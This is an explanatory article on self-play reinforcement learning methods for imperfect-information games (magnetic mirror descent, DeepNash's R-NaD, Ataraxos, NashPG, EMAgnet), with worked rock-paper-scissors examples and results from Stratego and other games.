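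Suppose an agent learning rock-paper-scissors by self-play plays rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each. Against this strategy, paper earns 0.4, rock earns 0 and scissors earns −0.4. With η at 1, one update gives 58% rock, 29% paper and 13% scissors. The probability of paper keeps growing until scissors becomes profitable, and the probability of scissors then grows until rock becomes profitable. With very small steps, the strategy would circle the equilibrium and return to its starting point, but larger steps move it further from the equilibrium on each lap.

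Magnetic mirror descent, a method from 2023, adds a pull towards a reference policy ρ. As Rudolph and colleagues set it out, each update chooses the strategy π that maximises

average payoff − α × KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) × KL(π, current strategy)

KL is a measure of how far one strategy is from another, and it is zero when they are the same. The constant α sets the strength of the pull, while the last term limits how far one update can go. For a single decision, the solution is

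new π(a) ∝ [current π(a) × e^(η × q(a)) × ρ(a)^(ηα)]^(1 / (1 + ηα))

where ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to one. Setting α to zero gives the plain update. If the reference makes every move equally likely, η is 1 and α is 0.5, the only difference is that each result is raised to the power 2/3 before rescaling, which evens out the probabilities. The first update then gives 50% rock, 31% paper and 18% scissors.

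The table follows both versions from the same start. Exploitability is in payoff per round.

| Round | No penalty: rock, paper, scissors | Exploitability | With penalty: rock, paper, scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60%, 20%, 20% | 0.40 | 60%, 20%, 20% | 0.40 |
| 3 | 32%, 60%, 8% | 0.28 | 33%, 43%, 24% | 0.10 |
| 6 | 5%, 64%, 31% | 0.59 | 28%, 36%, 36% | 0.08 |
| 9 | 5%, 12%, 83% | 0.71 | 33%, 31%, 35% | 0.04 |
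| 12 | 38%, 1%, 61% | 0.60 | 34%, 33%, 33% | 0.02 |

Close to the equilibrium, each round multiplies the strategy's distance from it by √(1 + η²/3) / (1 + ηα). This factor is about 1.15 without the penalty and 0.77 with it, so the penalty turns the circle into an inward spiral. With η at 1, the distance shrinks only if α is above about 0.15. With η at 0.1, α need only exceed about 0.017, so smaller steps allow a weaker penalty.

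A weaker penalty is better because the reference is rarely an equilibrium. If scissors won 2 points against paper instead of 1, the equilibrium would be 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors. With α at 0.5, the strategy would settle at 44% rock, 22% paper and 34% scissors, and an opponent who always threw rock would win an average of 0.12 points per round.

Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) proved in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* that a policy-gradient method in self-play can reach the equilibrium of the penalised game. Their guarantee covers the best version of the agent during training, which may not be the last. The penalised game's equilibrium can differ from the real game's. To reach an equilibrium of the real game, a developer can gradually weaken the penalty or keep moving the reference strategy.

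### DeepNash: moving the reference

DeepNash moves the reference. Its method, regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD), repeats three steps:

1. Change the game's rewards so that an agent loses reward for departing from a fixed reference policy.
2. Train the agent by self-play until it settles at the equilibrium of this changed game.
3. Make the resulting policy the new reference and start again.

In the example where scissors wins 2 points against paper, the first pass ends with an exploitability of 0.12. If each later pass starts from the previous result and keeps the same penalty, with α at 0.5, exploitability falls to 0.07, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.02. The fifth pass produces a strategy of 50% rock, 26% paper and 24% scissors. Once the reference is an equilibrium, the penalty no longer pulls the agent away from it.

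*NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that R-NaD's guarantee assumes an exact solution to every changed game, which a neural network does not provide. DeepNash approximates the second step with an update rule called neural replicator dynamics. It also blends gradually from one reference to the next and averages the network's weights over time, according to *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026). *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a network with four outputs, which estimate who will win, place the pieces before the game, choose a piece to move and choose where to move it.

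DeepNash won 42 of 50 games against people on the website Gravon in April 2022. The survey reports that it ranked third on the site and won nearly every match against existing programs. Sokota and colleagues, who built the rival system Ataraxos, argue that the result against people was less impressive than it looked, because most strong players had already left Gravon and DeepNash's opponents did not know they were facing a program. The opponents therefore had no reason to look for a program's weaknesses or to expect a successful trick to work again in another game.

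In a demonstration at the 2023 Stratego World Championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost nine, including to most of the highest-ranked players it faced. Its win rate was 68%, down from 84% on Gravon. The championship players were stronger, so the drop does not show whether knowing about the program helped them.

### Ataraxos: weakening the penalty

Ataraxos keeps the reference fixed and weakens the penalty instead. One network arranges the pieces and another moves them, and both learn from the same self-play games. For moves, the reference policy picks a random movable piece and then a random legal move for it. The penalty's strength in training iteration n is 0.05 / n^0.3, which falls to about 0.002 by the end. The system also makes its updates smaller as training goes on because, as the rock-paper-scissors example shows, a weak penalty can control only small updates.

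Sokota and colleagues found that it mattered how quickly the penalty weakened. If it weakened too slowly, the agent remained underdeveloped. If it weakened too quickly, the agent improved fast at first, but its play soon became predictable. It could then learn little more and was often easy to exploit.

Training took 163 million games and a week on 16 Nvidia H100 GPUs. The cost was under $8,000, including a third network that predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. DeepNash used about 5.5 billion games, and Sokota and colleagues estimate that it cost between $3 million and $4.5 million to train. They attribute the saving to a faster simulator and more efficient learning. Part of it came from training only on moves that seemed to make a clear difference to the result, which made each iteration about 2.5 times faster and improved the final agent.

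### Search with hidden pieces

Ataraxos also searches before each move, which DeepNash effectively did not do. Earlier search methods for hidden-information games became too expensive as the number of possible hidden states grew. Texas hold'em has only 1,326 possible private hands, while a Stratego player can face an enormous number of arrangements. Ataraxos samples a few instead:

1. The prediction network generates possible identities for the opponent's hidden pieces, based on what the opponent has done so far.
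2. For each legal move and each sampled arrangement, the system plays the move and continues the game with its move network choosing for both sides. It plays about 1,000 such continuations, each 40 moves long.
3. It estimates who is winning at the end of each continuation, and averages these estimates to give each legal move a value q.
4. It updates the network's move probabilities and draws its move from the result.

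The last step is magnetic mirror descent again, applied to one decision:

new π(a) ∝ [e^q(a) × ρ(a)^α × network π(a)^β]^(1 / (α + β))

Here α is 0.002 and β, which keeps the result close to the move network's choice, is 0.02. Suppose two moves are equally likely under the reference policy, and the network gives them probabilities of 70% and 30%. If the search values them at +0.10 and +0.12, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, the second move's probability rises from 30% to 53%, although the difference in value equals only one percentage point in win rate. Such a large change would be risky in training because it could disturb the network's choices in other positions, but the search changes only the current decision.

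The search raised Ataraxos's Elo rating from 2,095 to 2,218 and took 1.26 seconds per move on one GPU. When Sokota and colleagues set β to zero, the rating fell to 1,733, well below the network's rating without search. The search had learned to exploit quirks in its own network, which played the opponent's moves in every continuation. Other opponents did not have those quirks.

The prediction network has a related weakness. It learns only from Ataraxos's own games, so it interprets an opponent's moves as if Ataraxos had made them. An opponent who arranges or moves pieces unusually could mislead it. The researchers randomly switched off parts of the network during training to help it cope with unfamiliar play, but they do not report testing it against opponents trained to deceive it.

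### Ataraxos against people

Ataraxos won 15 games, drew four and lost one in a 20-game series against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who has been ranked first for more than 600 weeks. Counting each draw as half a win, it scored 85% in a game where chance and bluffing usually keep the margins between top players narrow.

The series also gave Niemeijer some chance to find weaknesses. He knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, he had three weeks to prepare between games, and he earned an extra $100 for each win. This made the match a better test of exploitability than DeepNash's anonymous games. Attendees at the 2025 World Championship then played 40 games against Ataraxos and won two.

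Niemeijer had more time to study a version for Barrage Stratego. He first played 50 games against its networks without search, winning 21, drawing three and losing 26. He then played 50 against the version with search, which arranged its pieces the same way and had a similar style. Despite this experience, he did worse, winning 14, drawing five and losing 31. The version without search also beat the third-ranked player by 36 wins to 12 and the fourth-ranked player by 29 wins to 17.

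The human lost each of these series, so none establishes a positive lower bound on exploitability. Niemeijer may have found some useful tactics, but not enough to win. A trained exploiter could play millions of games against a frozen copy of the agent, but Sokota and colleagues report neither such an exploiter nor an exploitability estimate for full Stratego.

A similar approach has produced strong play in the online game Generals.io, another large strategy game in which players see only part of the map. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent with plain policy-gradient self-play. After a week of training on four GPUs, it beat the two strongest humans by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. The first player lost 74% of the games despite having 256 in which to find a winning approach.

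### Comparing methods in games that can be solved

Rudolph and colleagues tested whether ordinary policy-gradient methods could do as well as methods designed for games. They used five two-player games with six to 27 million information states. One was Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice for each player. The other four were versions of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players do not see each other's moves. Each board game had one version in which a player who tries an occupied cell chooses again, and another in which the player loses the turn.

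They compared seven methods:

- three general policy-gradient methods: PPO, a variant called PPG, and magnetic mirror descent
- R-NaD, the method behind DeepNash
- neural fictitious self-play
- PSRO, which extends double oracle
- ESCHER, a neural version of counterfactual regret minimisation.

For each method in each game, the researchers tried 50 combinations of settings, with three runs of each. They then gave the best five combinations ten fresh runs each, so that a lucky result in the first stage would not decide the comparison. In total, they did 7,000 runs of ten million steps each.

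None of the other four methods outperformed the general policy-gradient methods in exact exploitability. R-NaD and neural fictitious self-play came close in some games, but ESCHER did poorly throughout. PSRO found exact equilibria in some runs of one version of Hex but was far behind in most other games. Direct matches gave a similar ranking.

Rudolph and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have found PPO weak because they used settings suited to single-agent learning. Settings that work in games with hidden information usually push much harder towards random play. Two of the researchers had helped to create magnetic mirror descent, and the team expected the general policy-gradient methods to win. They published all their settings and results and asked readers to examine how they had tuned the competing methods.

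The result has other limits. Four of the five games are similar, and the comparison included only one algorithm from each older approach, although PSRO alone has dozens of variants. Training for ten million steps may also favour methods that improve quickly, and preliminary tests suggested that every method would have kept improving with more training.

### NashPG, and a partial reply

Yu and colleagues accepted that R-NaD had done worse than policy gradients, but they suspected the cause was its update rule, neural replicator dynamics, rather than the moving reference. They replaced that rule with PPO and kept the rest of R-NaD. This sometimes worsened results in the smallest games but improved them substantially in larger ones. DeepNash's basic idea may therefore be sound even though its original learning rule is no longer competitive.

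Their own method, NashPG, combines a moving reference with ordinary policy gradients. It trains an agent by self-play with a fixed reference, copies the agent's current policy into the reference, and repeats. Most experiments used 25 rounds of 10,000 updates each. NashPG puts the penalty directly into the training objective instead of changing the rewards as R-NaD does, so it needs only about 20 lines of code beyond ordinary PPO self-play.

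Yu and colleagues proved that an idealised version of NashPG moves strictly closer to an equilibrium in every round until it reaches one. The proof does not cover the actual algorithm, which ends each round after a fixed number of updates and weights the penalty by how often the players reach each situation.

NashPG's exploitability was equal to or lower than that of the other methods in Leduc hold'em and in two of the hidden-move board games from the study by Rudolph and colleagues. In Kuhn poker, which has only 12 information states, its exploitability was about the same as theirs. For three larger games, Yu and colleagues trained PPO exploiters against the finished agents and also played NashPG directly against each of the other methods. The table gives NashPG's average payoff in those direct matches. In Liar's Dice and Battleship, a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. The poker payoffs are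 fractions of a player's chips.

| Opponent | Liar's Dice | Battleship | No-limit hold'em |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic mirror descent | +0.008 | +0.004 | +0.111 |
| Neural fictitious self-play | +0.119 | +0.174 | +0.163 |
| PSRO | +0.153 | +0.092 | +0.149 |
| R-NaD | +0.163 | +0.107 | +0.104 |

The methods ranked in broadly the same order against the exploiters and in direct matches. The clearest exception was that NashPG usually ended with lower exploitability than magnetic mirror descent, but the two were too close to separate in direct matches of Liar's Dice and Battleship. An agent can become less exploitable without winning more games against another strong agent, as the NashDreamer results in Goofspiel also suggest.

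The exploiters may have missed many weaknesses, because each started from scratch and trained for 10,000 updates, only 4% as many as the agents it attacked. The two measures may also generally agree because the agents differ greatly in basic skill. An agent that has not yet learned to play well tends to lose to both ordinary opponents and exploiters. The Street Fighter II agents showed that the measures can disagree once agents are better at beating each other.

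The poker results suggest that some of these agents were weak. Players started with 100 big blinds, so if each game was a single hand, a payoff of +0.111 would mean NashPG won about 11 big blinds per hand, while an opponent that always folded would lose only 0.75.

### EMAgnet and games full of bad moves

A penalty that pulls an agent towards random play treats good and bad moves alike. In a game with many useless moves, a strong penalty makes the agent waste time on them, while a weak one may not stop the cycling. Maidment and colleagues therefore replaced the random reference with a moving average of the agent's own recent networks. After each update, it changes as follows:

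reference weights ← (1 − τ) × reference weights + τ × current weights

where τ is small. As the agent abandons a bad move, the reference gradually does too. If the agent is cycling between several good moves, the average tends to retain all of them.

The researchers tested this method, EMAgnet, on biased rock-paper-scissors, four-card Goofspiel and Kuhn poker. They also made a harder version of each game in which players had to cross a small grid to reach the square for the move they wanted. Most routes did not lead to a useful square, and a player who ran out of time forfeited. Both baselines used a random reference, but one weakened the penalty at a steady rate and the other used a power law, as Ataraxos does. The table gives exact exploitability in payoff, averaged over the two seats and 24 runs. EMAgnet's figures are for the averaged policy, which was usually less exploitable than the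 latest one.

| Game | Steady weakening | Power law | EMAgnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.240 | 0.311 | 0.249 |
| Goofspiel | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.007 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0.013 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors, with grid | 0.367 | 0.500 | 0.179 |
| Goofspiel, with grid | 0.683 | 0.429 | 0.105 |
| Kuhn poker, with grid | 0.055 | 0.044 | 0.032 |

The differences in ordinary biased rock-paper-scissors are no larger than chance would explain. EMAgnet was better in the other games, and its advantage in rock-paper-scissors appeared once players had to cross the grid. Adding a forfeit move alone, which always scored worse than losing, also gave EMAgnet a lead in rock-paper-scissors. Real games contain many bad moves, so this could matter in practice. However, Maidment and colleagues tested only small games and trained no exploiters, so their results do not show how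 robust EMAgnet would be in a game like Stratego.

### Whether low exploitability carries over to larger games

Methods that work in small games may work less well in large ones, and vice versa. Replacing R-NaD's update rule with PPO could hurt in Kuhn poker but helped in larger games. Yu and colleagues found that gradually weakening the penalty made training in Kuhn poker unstable, and exploitability eventually rose in every setting they tried. Ataraxos became the strongest Stratego program by weakening its penalty on a carefully tuned schedule, but a similar power-law schedule left the agent with an exploitability of 0.5 in rock-paper-scissors with a grid.

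Rudolph and colleagues give one reason for such differences. In a small game, an agent meets the same few situations repeatedly and has to learn precise probabilities for them, whereas in a large game it has to play well in a vast number of situations it has never seen. Even their five test games are much smaller than Stratego.

This difference matters for exploitability because the penalty mainly addresses cycling and predictable play, and does not give the agent experience of every position an opponent might create. A strong penalty early in training makes the agent try more unusual moves, but the agent still plays weakly then, and its moves become less varied as the penalty shrinks. Ataraxos saw about 208 billion moves in training, which is still a minute fraction of the game. KataGo's weakness with rings came from positions that its self-play rarely reached, in a game where good players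 do not need to randomise at all. An agent could learn to bluff at nearly the right frequencies and still have a weakness of that kind.

Exact results in small games are therefore good evidence that a learning rule can find an equilibrium when it has enough experience of every situation, but weak evidence that a particular Stratego agent would resist an exploiter. Niemeijer's matches are more relevant, but human opponents may miss an agent's weaknesses, since human players learned to beat KataGo only with the help of a trained exploiter.

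Such a test would be hard to run on DeepNash now. When Sokota and colleagues asked DeepMind for a match against Ataraxos, DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked. Ataraxos is a more practical target because its code is public and a complete training run costs less than $8,000. Someone could train a copy, freeze it and spend several times that amount on exploiters, all for far less than the original DeepNash cost.
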